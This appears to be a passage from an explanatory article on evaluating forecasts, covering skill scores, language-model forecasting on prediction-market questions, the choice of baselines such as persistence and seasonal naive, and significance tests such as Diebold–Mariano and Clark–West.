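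The decomposition is exact only when all forecasts in a group are equal, so grouping similar probabilities introduces a small error. Chance alone also tends to make resolution slightly positive. If we assign N cases at random to K groups, the expected resolution is (K − 1)/(N − 1) times the uncertainty.

### Language models on Polymarket questions

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions sampled from Polymarket's records. Each model had to return a probability from the question alone, without search.

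The main results cover about 1,500 questions that resolved after 30 June 2025. For every question, the baseline predicts the share of "yes" outcomes in that set. Its Brier score is 0.216, so the less common answer occurred about 32% of the time. The table converts the published Brier scores to skill scores.

| Model | Brier score | Skill against the base rate | Skill against always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
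| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.08 | 0.06 |

Qwen 7B beats a forecaster who always says 50%, but does worse than one who always states the base rate. Qwen 32B does slightly better than the base-rate forecaster, but the difference could be due to chance. The Claude models clearly beat that forecaster, though their error is only 11% to 15% lower.

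Li and colleagues also decompose the scores of an Opus model. On the later questions, reliability is 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. With ten groups, luck alone would produce a resolution of about 0.001, so the model separates likely from unlikely events. Perfect calibration would raise the model's skill score from 0.10 to 0.16.

On questions that resolved by the end of 2024, which the model may have seen in training, its Brier score was higher, at 0.207. Uncertainty was also higher on these questions, at 0.233, so the difference in Brier scores does not show that the model forecasts new events better than old ones. Its skill was about the same on both sets (0.11 on the older questions and 0.10 on the newer ones), and its resolution was better on the older questions, at 0.048.

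The Claude models all date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. Some of the later questions were also not new to the models. About 480 of Sonnet 4.6's 1,152 questions resolved before its stated training cutoff, though it did no better than Sonnet 4.5.

Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that Brier score decompositions do not carry over easily from repeated forecasts of one kind of event to mixed sets of questions. The Polymarket sample covers nine domains, including sport, weather and politics. If "yes" is more common in some domains than in others, a model can gain resolution just by recognising the domain. A separate base rate for each domain would be a harder baseline and would show how much of the model's skill comes from recognising domains.

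### Language models that can search

Search improves forecasts considerably, and researchers usually compare systems that use it with a harder baseline, the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against the market price |
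|---|---|---|
| Language model, no search | 0.116 | −0.21 |
| Language model, no search, given the price | 0.103 | −0.07 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 | 0 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 | 0.11 |
| Language model with search, given the price | 0.075 | 0.22 |

Without search, the model did worse than the market price even when the price was in its prompt, so copying the price would have scored better. With search, the skill was positive, but the test had only 76 questions. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from 322 actively traded markets, the complete system scored 0.126 and the price scored 0.111, a skill of −0.14. Combining the two forecasts gave a better score than either alone, so the system's forecasts still contained information that the price lacked.

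More recent tests often use the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always predicting 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The index doesn't compare forecasts with the base rate, so a score above 50 is not necessarily evidence of skill. On the Polymarket questions, Qwen 7B would score 51.6, while always predicting the base rate would score 53.5.

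*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) compares four systems that use search with a baseline that uses no language model. The baseline is the market price for market questions, and the base rate for that type of question for those generated from datasets, such as whether a share price will rise. Only Murphy's own system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, significantly beat the baseline overall, with a Brier Index of 73.3 against 69.9. Grok 4.20 and a system from the company Cassi scored above the baseline by margins that could be due to chance, and Foresight-32B scored below it.

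The advantage was clearest on the dataset questions, where Kevin Murphy's system scored about 0.139 and the base rate 0.174 after conversion back to Brier scores, a skill of 0.20. No system significantly beat the market price on market questions. The system's advantage may be slightly inflated, because the test used past events and an audit found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the search results that the system kept.

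In a larger comparison, *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous forum author Dominus (2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entries as of August 2026. On market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompts, which makes the test somewhat harsh. Against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries still scored no better than a forecaster who copied it.

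ForecastBench also runs its own language models without the help that competitors' systems have. According to Dominus, these models had a median Brier Index of 51.5 on market questions without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

The best systems are nevertheless strong forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison uses a statistical adjustment to account for the humans and systems answering different questions. This finding is consistent with the results against the market price, since the superforecasters' own lead over the market is small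 and is based on only 57 resolved questions.

### Averaging skill over many tasks

An evaluator with several tasks can add up the errors before dividing or average the ratios of model error to baseline error, and the two methods can give skill scores with opposite signs. Suppose a baseline's mean error is 100 units for one product and 1 unit for another, while a model's errors are 90 and 2. Adding first gives a skill of 1 − 92/101 = 0.09, while averaging the ratios, 0.9 and 2, gives 1 − 1.45 = −0.45. Adding first makes sense if every unit of error matters equally, but it lets the product with larger errors dominate the score, and it does not work when tasks have different units.

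When the ratios are averaged, which model scores higher can also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose model A has errors of 1 and 4 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 2 and 2. Against a baseline with errors of 4 and 4, A's average skill is 0.375 and B's is 0.5. Against a baseline with errors of 2 and 8, A's is 0.5 and B's is 0.375.

Shchur and colleagues avoid this by using the geometric mean:

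skill = 1 − exp(average over tasks of ln(model's error/baseline's error)).

Both models then have a skill of 0.5 against either baseline. The logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, so changing the baseline shifts every model's average by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. Halving the error on one task also cancels doubling it on another.

A single perfect forecast would have an error ratio of zero, making the geometric mean zero and the overall skill 1, however bad the other forecasts were. Shchur and colleagues therefore limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. With 100 tasks, one task at either limit changes the geometric mean by less than 5%.

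The baseline is Seasonal Naive, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The table shows some of the results. The win rates and the first skill column are based on forecasts of the whole distribution.

| Model | Win rate against other models | Skill, distribution | Skill, point forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% | 2.3% |
| LightGBM | 31.8% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
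| Seasonal Naive | 19.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Naive (last value) | 12.7% | −45.4% | −16.7% |

Amazon's pretrained network Chronos-2 ranked first when the benchmark's Amazon-led team ran these tests. *TabPFN-3* (2026), from Prior Labs, reports that Prior Labs' own newer time-series model ranked second.

AutoETS, an automatic statistical method, shows why negative skill scores matter. It wins slightly more comparisons than LightGBM, but its skill at forecasting distributions is far below zero, presumably because its worst forecasts are very bad. Replacing negative skill with zero on each task would keep a few failures from dominating the average, but it would also have hidden this result. The replacement can also make a model with no average skill appear to have some. For example, a model with a skill of 0.2 on half its tasks and −0.2 on the other half averages zero before the replacement and 0.1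 after it.

Missing results need similar care. When a model crashes or runs out of time, fev-bench gives it Seasonal Naive's score, which counts as zero skill. AutoETS failed on three tasks, and because its overall skill is negative, these zeros probably raised its average slightly. If a model saw a task's data in training, fev-bench gives it the score of another network, Chronos-Bolt. Moirai-2.0 gets this substitute score on 28% of the tasks, so its skill of 39.3% partly reflects Chronos-Bolt's, which is 38.9%.

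A baseline error near zero can ruin any of these averages. If a spare part sold one unit on one day in the middle of a 100-day history, the average absolute daily change is 2/99, or about 0.02. A forecast that is off by one unit then has a MASE of about 50. MASE is undefined for a part that never sold. Shchur and colleagues checked that their tasks do not have this problem, but it is common in demand data.

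### Ratio or plain difference

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is proper. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows that stating p for an event with probability q has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q.

The Brier skill score can be improper, meaning that forecasters can sometimes improve their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this can happen when the baseline is the base rate of the test sample, because the outcomes then affect the baseline's Brier score, by which the forecaster's score is divided. Suppose a test has four questions. One is certain to resolve "yes", two are certain to resolve "no", and the last has a 50% chance of resolving "yes". If the last question resolves "yes",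 the base rate is 1/2 and the baseline's Brier score is 1/4. If it resolves "no", they are 1/4 and 3/16. The same error on that question therefore lowers the skill score more if it resolves "no", so the forecast with the best expected skill is about 43% instead of the honest 50%.

With many questions, one outcome hardly changes the divisor and the gain from misreporting disappears, so the effect on the Polymarket results is negligible. On a test with few questions, taking the base rate from earlier data does not fully solve the problem, because the baseline's error still depends on which events happen. Subtracting the model's Brier score from the baseline's solves it, because a forecaster cannot influence the baseline's score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this difference, with the market price as the baseline, to score forecasting agents.

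*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) argues for the plain difference more generally, partly because a perfect score can be unattainable. Weather forecasters start from imperfect measurements of the atmosphere, so even a flawless model could not predict every outcome with certainty. A skill of 0.3 means the forecast gets 30% of the way from the baseline's score to a perfect one, but it might already be the best anyone could do. Dividing by the gap to the best attainable score would be more informative, but forecasters rarely know that score. For the log score of a continuous quantity, the perfect score is infinite, so the ratio has no useful meaning.

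Wheatcroft also shows that the ratio is biased in small samples. Suppose a model and a baseline are equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, so the true skill score is zero. The ratio of their mean squared errors over N cases follows an F distribution with mean N/(N − 2), so the expected skill score is 1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2). This is −0.25 for 10 cases, −0.02 for 102 and about −0.001 for 1,500. The bias arises because an unusually small baseline error raises the ratio by more than an unusually large one lowers it. In his simulations with two equally good probability forecasters, the skill versions of the Brier and log scores were also biased, but the plain differences were not.

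His last objection is that taking a ratio loses the meaning of the original scores. With logarithms to base 2, a difference in log score is the average number of bits of information gained, and one can use it to work out how much more probability the model gave to the actual outcomes than the baseline did. The skill score alone is not enough to work this out. A 25% reduction in mean absolute error is also easier to understand than a 25% reduction in squared error. Skill scores based on different errors are not comparable, so the forecast with a Theil's U of 0.9 has a skill of 0.19 on mean squared error but 0.10 on root mean squared error.

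These are good reasons not to report skill alone, but the plain difference also has a weakness, because its size depends on the questions. A Brier improvement of 0.02 is modest on the Polymarket questions but impossible on Finley's tornadoes, where always forecasting the base rate of 1.8% already gives a Brier score of 0.018. Publishing the raw scores of both the model and the baseline avoids the choice, since readers can then calculate the difference, the ratio, or the skill against another baseline.

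## Choosing the baseline

For sequential data, the standard baselines differ mainly in which past values they use. Climatology forecasts the long-run average, or the average for that time of year. Persistence repeats the last value, and the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday or the same month last year. A first-order autoregressive forecast combines the last value with the long-run average. Evaluators also use small fitted models, such as a linear regression on the last few values.

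All of these baselines are easy to compute, and even persistence can be hard to outperform. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a 2014 study by Morlidge in which half of the forecasts across several businesses did not improve on persistence.

### The mean, the last value or a mixture

Take a stationary series, one whose mean, variance and correlations stay the same over time. Let μ be its mean, S its variance and ρ the correlation between successive values. Now consider forecasts of the form μ + a(yₜ − μ), which start at the mean and go a fraction a of the way to the last value. Climatology is a = 0 and persistence is a = 1. Both yₜ₊₁ − μ and yₜ − μ have variance S, and their covariance is ρS, so the expected squared error is

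S(1 − 2aρ + a²) = S(1 − ρ²) + S(a − ρ)².

The error is S for climatology and 2S(1 − ρ) for persistence. The smallest error, S(1 − ρ²), comes from setting a = ρ, which gives the first-order autoregressive forecast.

| ρ | Climatology | Persistence | Best mixture | R² of a model that copies the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | S | 1.40S | 0.91S | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | S | 1.00S | 0.75S | 0 |
| 0.9 | S | 0.20S | 0.19S | 0.80 |

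Persistence is harder to beat than climatology when ρ is above 0.5, and easier when ρ is below it. At ρ = 0.9, a model that copies its last input has an R² of 0.80, which most readers would consider good, but its skill against persistence is zero. Even the best mixture of the two has a skill of only 0.05 against persistence, so a model may only be able to improve slightly on persistence for such a series. World models also need a copying baseline, because they predict the next state of an environment that has mostly not changed.

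An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake. At ρ = 0.3, a model that always predicts the mean has a skill of 1 − 1/1.40 = 0.29 against persistence. Using the mixture as the baseline avoids both mistakes and requires estimating only the mean and ρ from the training data.

For a forecast several steps ahead, ρ is the correlation between values that many steps apart. Suppose it is 0.9 for one step and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step. At seven steps it is 0.48, and climatology becomes more accurate than persistence. At ten steps, climatology has a skill of 0.23 against persistence. A benchmark that covers many forecast lengths may therefore need different baselines for different lengths.

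### Random walks

A random walk without drift is a series in which each value is the last one plus an unpredictable step that averages zero. If σ² is the variance of a step, a forecast f made h steps ahead has an expected squared error of

(yₜ − f)² + hσ².

The forecaster has no influence on the second term, and the first is zero when f = yₜ. So persistence is the best possible forecast for squared error, and a more complex model can beat it only by luck. (If the steps have a known average other than zero, the best forecast adds h times that average.)

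Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, simulated a random walk and made a new forecast at every step. The root mean squared error was 0.96 for persistence, 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. The gaps are small because all three models had learned to follow the series much as persistence does. On another random walk, with forecasts up to 60 steps ahead from a single starting point, the errors were 3.04 for persistence, 3.18 for the random forest and 35.22 for the neural network.

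The mean is almost useless as a baseline for a random walk. The walk tends to move away from its starting point, so its variance around its own mean grows with the length of the test, averaging about nσ²/6 over n steps, where σ² is the variance of one step. Over 1,000 steps, that is about 167 times the mean squared error of copying the last value. Copying therefore gets an R² of about 0.99, even though the only predictable thing about the series is that each value will be near the previous one.

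A plot can be just as misleading. A persistence forecast has the same shape as the real series, shifted one step to the right, so over a few hundred steps the two lines almost coincide. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that readers judge the horizontal gap between the lines, which is only one step. The error is the vertical gap, which can be large wherever the series rises or falls steeply. On a monthly series with a yearly pattern, the persistence forecast seemed to follow the data closely but had a root mean squared error of 31.23, compared with 29.93 for exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method.

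A good forecast can also look bad. No forecast of a random walk is better than persistence, yet persistence gives a flat line when forecasting many steps ahead from a single starting point, which seems obviously wrong for a series that moves.

In the preprint of their paper, Hewamalage and colleagues suggest plotting forecasts against actual values, without a time axis. This is less helpful if the series covers a wide range, because a forecast that copies the last value will still lie close to the diagonal. Plotting the predicted change from the last value against the actual change is more revealing, because a copy always predicts a change of zero.

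### Exchange rates and share prices

Financial prices are close to random walks, because traders act on any public information about future prices until the current price reflects it. Machine-learning researchers have nevertheless used a dataset of daily exchange rates as a standard test of long-range forecasting, often without persistence as a baseline. Hewamalage and colleagues added that baseline and reran one of the models tested on the dataset, Autoformer, a transformer published in 2021. The table gives mean squared errors for forecasts of increasing length.

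| Days forecast | Persistence | Autoformer, published | Autoformer, rerun | Skill of the published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.078 | 0.197 | 0.149 | −1.53 |
| 192 | 0.158 | 0.300 | 0.299 | −0.90 |
| 336 | 0.287 | 0.509 | 0.460 | −0.77 |
| 720 | 0.817 | 1.447 | 1.552 | −0.77 |

Autoformer takes hours to run on an ordinary processor, and its error is at least 60% higher than that of persistence, which copies the last value. Persistence's errors are reasonably consistent with a random walk. For a random walk, the expected error averaged over a forecast of H days is σ²(H + 1)/2, which roughly doubles between 96 and 192 days, as the observed error does.

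A later model, FiLM, appeared to beat persistence at 720 days, with a published error of 0.727 against 0.817 for persistence. Hewamalage and colleagues ran its code in five trials, each an average of five runs, and got errors between 1.100 and 1.491. They conclude that the published result was most likely due to chance. They also list eight more papers that used the same dataset without the persistence baseline. Each new model in this line of work could beat its predecessors and still be worse than persistence.

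Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025), in *Mind the Naive Forecast!*, tested eight methods, from standard statistical models to a transformer and gradient-boosted trees. None consistently beat persistence on two popular datasets of exchange rates and share prices. Many beat it significantly on macroeconomic price indices, which are more predictable, so the methods themselves were not the problem. Volatility also reduced the accuracy of the machine-learning models more than that of the statistical ones. *Movement-Prediction-Adjusted Naïve Forecast* (2024) cites Moosa's similar 2013 finding that the errors of forecasting models grow faster with volatility than those of persistence.

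The right baseline for a market also depends on whether the data are prices or returns. A return is the relative change in price, so forecasting an unchanged price is equivalent to forecasting a return of zero. For returns, the average is a stronger baseline than the last value, because successive returns are almost uncorrelated and copying the last one has about twice the squared error of predicting the average. A model that always predicts the average return would have a skill of about 0.5 against the last-return baseline.

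The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) compares the historical average with about a dozen methods that forecast each series from its own past. On asset returns, the median R² was −0.04 for classical statistical methods and −0.03 for deep learning, so neither beat the historical average. On basis spreads, which are price gaps that tend to widen when funding is scarce, the medians were 0.57 and 0.62.

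The historical average is a weak baseline for basis spreads, so the figures for them are less impressive than they look. On a stationary series with ρ = 0.81, copying the last value would also have an R² of 0.62. MASE is more informative because it compares errors with the typical past change in the series. The median MASE was 1.78 for the historical average, 0.69 for the classical methods and 0.49 for deep learning. This suggests that the models learned something beyond copying, but confirming this would require persistence's error on the same test period.

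### Seasonal data

If a series has a strong daily or yearly cycle, persistence can be easy to beat, so the minimum baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last season's value. This can also be too easy to beat. Suppose each value is a fixed seasonal pattern plus independent noise with variance σ². The seasonal naive forecast then has an expected squared error of 2σ², because the old value is noisy too. Averaging the same point in the cycle over k past seasons reduces this to σ²(1 + 1/k). With ten seasons of history, the average has a skill of 0.45 against the seasonal naive forecast without any model. However, the seasonal naive forecast adapts faster if the pattern changes.

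Informer, a transformer model that won an outstanding paper award at the AAAI conference in 2021, shows how much better a model can look when the baseline is non-seasonal. Its developers tested it on hourly electrical transformer temperatures and electricity use, which have clear daily cycles. Their statistical baselines included ARIMA, a family of models that combine past values and past errors, but they used a version that could not represent these cycles. Hewamalage and colleagues added sine and cosine terms to ARIMA for the daily, weekly and yearly cycles.

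| Mean squared error | Temperature, 720 hours | Electricity use, 960 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | 0.269 | 0.582 |
| ARIMA without seasons | 0.659 | 1.370 |
| ARIMA with seasonal terms | 0.140 | 0.433 |

On the temperature data, Informer's skill is 0.59 against the first version of ARIMA and −0.92 against the second, seasonal version. The seasonal version also beat the five other methods in the original comparison. Including many methods in a comparison doesn't make it a good test if none of them suits the data.

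*Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem affects most research on long-range forecasting. The field relies on nine standard datasets, most of which have strong, stable cycles. Any method that can learn a repeating pattern does well on them, so the benchmarks cannot show whether a complicated network is good at anything harder. The paper compiles published results and adds a plain autoregression, a linear regression on past values that it dates to 1951. The table shows mean squared errors on the same temperature data, this time for all seven variables together.

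| Model | 96 hours | 192 hours | 336 hours | 720 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer (2021) | 0.865 | 1.008 | 1.107 | 1.181 |
| Autoformer (2021) | 0.449 | 0.500 | 0.521 | 0.514 |
| iTransformer (2024) | 0.386 | 0.441 | 0.487 | 0.503 |
| TimeMixer++ (2025) | 0.361 | 0.416 | 0.430 | 0.467 |
| Autoregression | 0.358 | 0.390 | 0.410 | 0.424 |
| Lowest error in the compilation | 0.357 | 0.386 | 0.401 | 0.417 |

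The error fell by about 60% in the four years between Informer and TimeMixer++, but this seems only to have brought the networks' error down to that of a linear autoregression. Leaving the autoregression out of the comparison makes the drop look like rapid progress.

The evidence is limited because the rows in the table come from different papers, whose set-ups may differ, and because the plain autoregression is never quite the best, though at 96 hours only an automatic version of it does better. On a more finely sampled version of the data, a small pretrained network called TTM has errors 1% to 8% lower. The argument also applies to these datasets, not to deep learning in general. On the more varied tasks of fev-bench, the network Chronos-2 clearly beat both the seasonal naive forecast and the statistical method AutoETS. Saqur and colleagues recommend using more varied data and making simple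 baselines compulsory.

### Fitted models as baselines

Researchers can compare a model with a trivial baseline to test whether it has learned anything useful, or with a small fitted model to test whether its extra complexity is worth having.

The main obstacle to fitted baselines is that someone has to build them. In their October 2026 study of 36 published tasks, Ellington and colleagues measured how far a language model can do this work. Claude Opus 5 received each task's training data and had one chance to write and run a script, with four processor cores, 30 minutes and no pretrained weights. The researchers repeated this five times per task and scored each result by its simple baseline strength:

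(simple baseline − trivial predictor)/(published model − trivial predictor).

This is a skill score that uses the published model in place of a perfect one. The median across tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The typical baseline matched or beat the published model on 12 tasks. It recovered less than half of the gap on six others, all of which had raw sequences or molecular structures as inputs.

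These baselines are more complex than the word "simple" suggests. The prompt asked for a reasonable model, and of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. Another 23 attempts crashed. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged.

Ellington and colleagues also took the published models' scores from the papers instead of running the models again under the same conditions, so those scores had no chance to improve. The language model had access to the published score it had to beat in at least 23 of the tasks, and its training data may have included some of the papers or datasets. Memorization probably doesn't explain much of the result, though. In a follow-up on nine tasks, removing the paper's text lowered the median strength only from 0.88 to 0.82. The median was 0.17 when the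 model had the abstract and test inputs but not the task's training data.

A strength of 95% can mean very different things, because it depends on how bad the trivial predictor is. In a task on the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor has an error of 11.2 and the published model 0.254. A baseline that recovers 95% of that gap still has an error of 0.80, three times that of the published model. In a task on solubility, the two errors are 1.10 and 0.95, and a baseline at 95% is within 1% of the published model. For gene expression after drug treatment, the trivial predictor's correlation with the measurements is already 0.86, against 0.97 for the published model. (Predicting the mean is often a strong baseline in cell biology.)

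The study shows that a reasonable baseline now takes about half an hour to compute on four cores, so authors and reviewers have little excuse for omitting one. It does not show that deep learning contributes only 4.5% in these fields.

### A baseline for sparse events

Some data need a baseline designed around the decision the forecasts will inform. A repair firm, for example, may need to know on which days a machine is likely to need a visit, regardless of the size of the job. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested 12 time-series foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large collections of series, on this kind of question. Each model received the history of a sparse series, such as one customer's purchases or taxi pickups at one location, and forecast the next 64 days or hours. The researchers then checked whether the periods with higher forecasts were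 the ones with events.

Schoess and von Wangenheim used simple baselines that need no training, such as how often events had occurred at the same point in past seasons, or a score that only rises or only falls with distance into the future. Croston's method, a classic forecast for intermittent demand, would have been useless as a baseline because it gives every future period the same value and so has zero ranking skill. The table shows AUC skill, which is twice the area under the ROC curve, minus one, so a random ordering scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

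| Dataset | Reference | Median model minus reference | Best model minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon purchases | 0.024 | −0.017 | −0.006 |
| Favorita store sales | 0.114 | −0.012 | 0.005 |
| M5 store sales | 0.062 | −0.022 | 0.001 |
| New York taxi pickups | 0.310 | −0.053 | 0.020 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.016 | −0.003 | 0.004 |

The median model scored below the reference on all five datasets, and on the Amazon data every model did. Measured by average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the median model beat the reference on three datasets, but no model beat it by more than 0.031 on any of them.

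Developers trained these models to predict amounts, not to rank events. Seven of the 12 also use the median as their point forecast, as TimesFM-3 did on spare parts, so an event with a 1% chance and one with a 49% chance both get a forecast of zero. Averaging the predicted quantiles raised the largest gain in average precision from 0.031 to 0.057. The reference also had a small advantage, because the researchers used event labels from separate validation data to choose the best of four or six candidates.

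The networks contained more information than their forecasts showed. Schoess and von Wangenheim trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of six networks, and in 29 of 30 comparisons the classifier ranked events better than the same network's forecast. The classifiers had learned from event labels, so an untrained baseline was no longer a fair comparison, and Schoess and von Wangenheim trained gradient-boosted trees on the raw history with the same labels. The best classifiers beat the trees by small margins on three datasets, but on the Wikipedia data all six did much worse than the trees.

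They also repeated the test with randomly initialised copies of the networks. Pretraining usually helped five of the six networks, but the random copy of the sixth, Timer, did better than the pretrained version on three of the five datasets. Without this control, one might have credited Timer's pretraining with performance that came from its architecture and the classifier.

### Fixing the baseline before the results

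A researcher who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can usually find one that the model beats, if there are enough candidates. Reporting the best of many baselines on the test set makes the baseline look too strong, because its score is partly luck. An evaluator can avoid both problems by choosing the baseline on validation data, as Schoess and von Wangenheim did, and writing down the choice before scoring the model on the test set. For a stationary series, the evaluator can use the formulas above to estimate the errors of climatology, persistence and their mixture from the training data before training a network.

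The written record of the chosen baseline should include details that can weaken it, such as its seasonal period and training loss. For hourly electricity use, a seasonal naive forecast will miss the difference between Friday and Saturday if it repeats the previous day instead of the previous week. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers in which every method is scored on absolute error but only the proposed method is trained to minimise it, with competitors trained to minimise squared error instead.

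The implementation of a baseline can matter more than the choice of method. Saqur and colleagues list three error scores for DLinear, a simple linear model, on the same 720-hour task. The error was 0.605 in the paper that introduced DLinear, 0.839 in a later paper and 0.743 when Saqur and colleagues ran the model themselves. A new model with an error of 0.70 would beat the last two results but not the first. Researchers who rerun a baseline should therefore check that they can reproduce its published score, and explain any difference.

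The baseline should also have the same information as the model. On the taxi data, the linear classifiers of Schoess and von Wangenheim beat logistic regression on the raw history by a median of 0.087 in average-precision skill. But the networks rescaled each stretch of data, while the regression relied on averages from an earlier year. Fitting the regression on data from the test year raised its score by 0.086, nearly the whole gap.

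Sometimes a model has information that no forecaster could have, for instance when researchers smooth or rescale a whole series before separating the test period, which lets future values influence the inputs. Hewamalage and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting an entire simulated random walk into fast and slow components and training a model on them, and that model performed best. No model should beat persistence on a random walk, so running the full procedure on simulated random walks is a simple test for leaks. A model that clearly beats persistence there has almost certainly used future values.

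## Testing whether an advantage over the baseline is more than chance

A complex model can beat persistence on a random walk only by luck, which sometimes happens when the test is short. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a large enough dataset should reveal that such a win is spurious. To work out how large the dataset must be, evaluators start with the loss differential, which is the model's loss minus the baseline's loss on the same case. It is negative when the model did better.

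Taking the difference in loss case by case matters because some cases are hard for every forecaster. Suppose the two losses each have a standard deviation of 1 across cases and a correlation of 0.95. The variance of their difference is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1. An evaluator who treated the losses as unrelated would use a variance of 2 and need 20 times as many cases to detect the same advantage. For the same reason, separate error bars on two scores can overlap widely even when one model is clearly better.

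### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for forecasts in 1995. It divides the mean difference in loss between the model and the baseline by the standard error of that mean. The test works with any loss, and the forecast errors need not be normally distributed.

If the n differentials are independent, the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. Forecasts several steps ahead break this assumption. Monday's forecast for Wednesday and Tuesday's forecast for Thursday both miss whatever unexpected happens on Wednesday, so their errors tend to move together. With forecasts h steps ahead, this overlap links differentials up to h − 1 steps apart. Let γ₀ be the variance of the differentials and γⱼ the covariance between differentials j steps apart. The test then uses

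V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁) and DM = (mean differential)/√(V/n).

In a large sample with no true difference, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts, each two days ahead. Its average loss is 0.07 lower than that of persistence, and the loss differentials have a standard deviation of 0.30. If the differentials are independent, the standard error is 0.03 and the statistic is −2.33, with a p-value of 0.02. If successive differentials have a correlation of 0.4, V is 0.09 + 2 × 0.036 = 0.162, the statistic changes to −1.74, and the p-value rises to 0.08.

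Small samples need more care. With h = 2, the estimate of V is negative whenever the estimated correlation between neighbours is below −0.5, and then the statistic does not exist. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this happens frequently at sample sizes that economists really use. One remedy is an estimator that cannot go negative, for example one that gives distant covariances less weight. A common correction also multiplies the statistic by

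√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n]

and compares it with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the 100 two-day forecasts the factor is 0.985 and hardly matters. For 20 forecasts made eight steps ahead it is 0.62.

Twenty years after the original paper, Diebold wrote that he and Mariano had meant the test for comparing forecasts, whatever had produced them. Most researchers were using it to compare models, by holding back part of their data and pretending to forecast it. Diebold thought that simpler comparisons using the full sample were more convincing for comparing models. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) commented that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those from surveys, because so few such forecasts exist.

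Some evidence supports Diebold's complaint. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) cites work by Inoue and Kilian in which tests on held-out data had less power than tests on the full sample and gave no extra protection against data mining, provided both used appropriate critical values. Clark and McCracken think the best reason to hold out data is that it can reveal changes in predictive ability over time. The advice to use the full sample suits small regressions, where theory predicts how much a useless input improves the fit. It does not apply to a large network that can memorise its training data, so machine-learning researchers have to rely on held-out data.

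### When the baseline is a special case of the model

A constant baseline is a special case of most trained models, because a network whose input weights are all zero outputs a constant. Statisticians call the two models nested, and the larger one is at a disadvantage when its extra parameters are useless.

If returns have a true mean of zero and variance σ², a baseline that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of σ². A larger model that predicts the average of the last R returns has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/R), because that average has a variance of σ²/R. With 50 past returns, the model's expected squared error is 2% higher than the baseline's, although the two would make identical predictions if the model used the true mean. In a linear regression with k useless inputs, the expected squared error increases by roughly kσ²/R.

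Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove this penalty. Let ŷ₁ be the baseline's forecast, ŷ₂ the model's and y the outcome. For each case they compute

f = (y − ŷ₁)² − [(y − ŷ₂)² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²].

Without the last term, f would be the ordinary loss differential with its sign reversed. In the example, the last term averages σ²/R, which cancels the penalty, so f averages zero when the extra parameter is useless. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the model has predictive content if the mean of f divided by its standard error is above 1.645.

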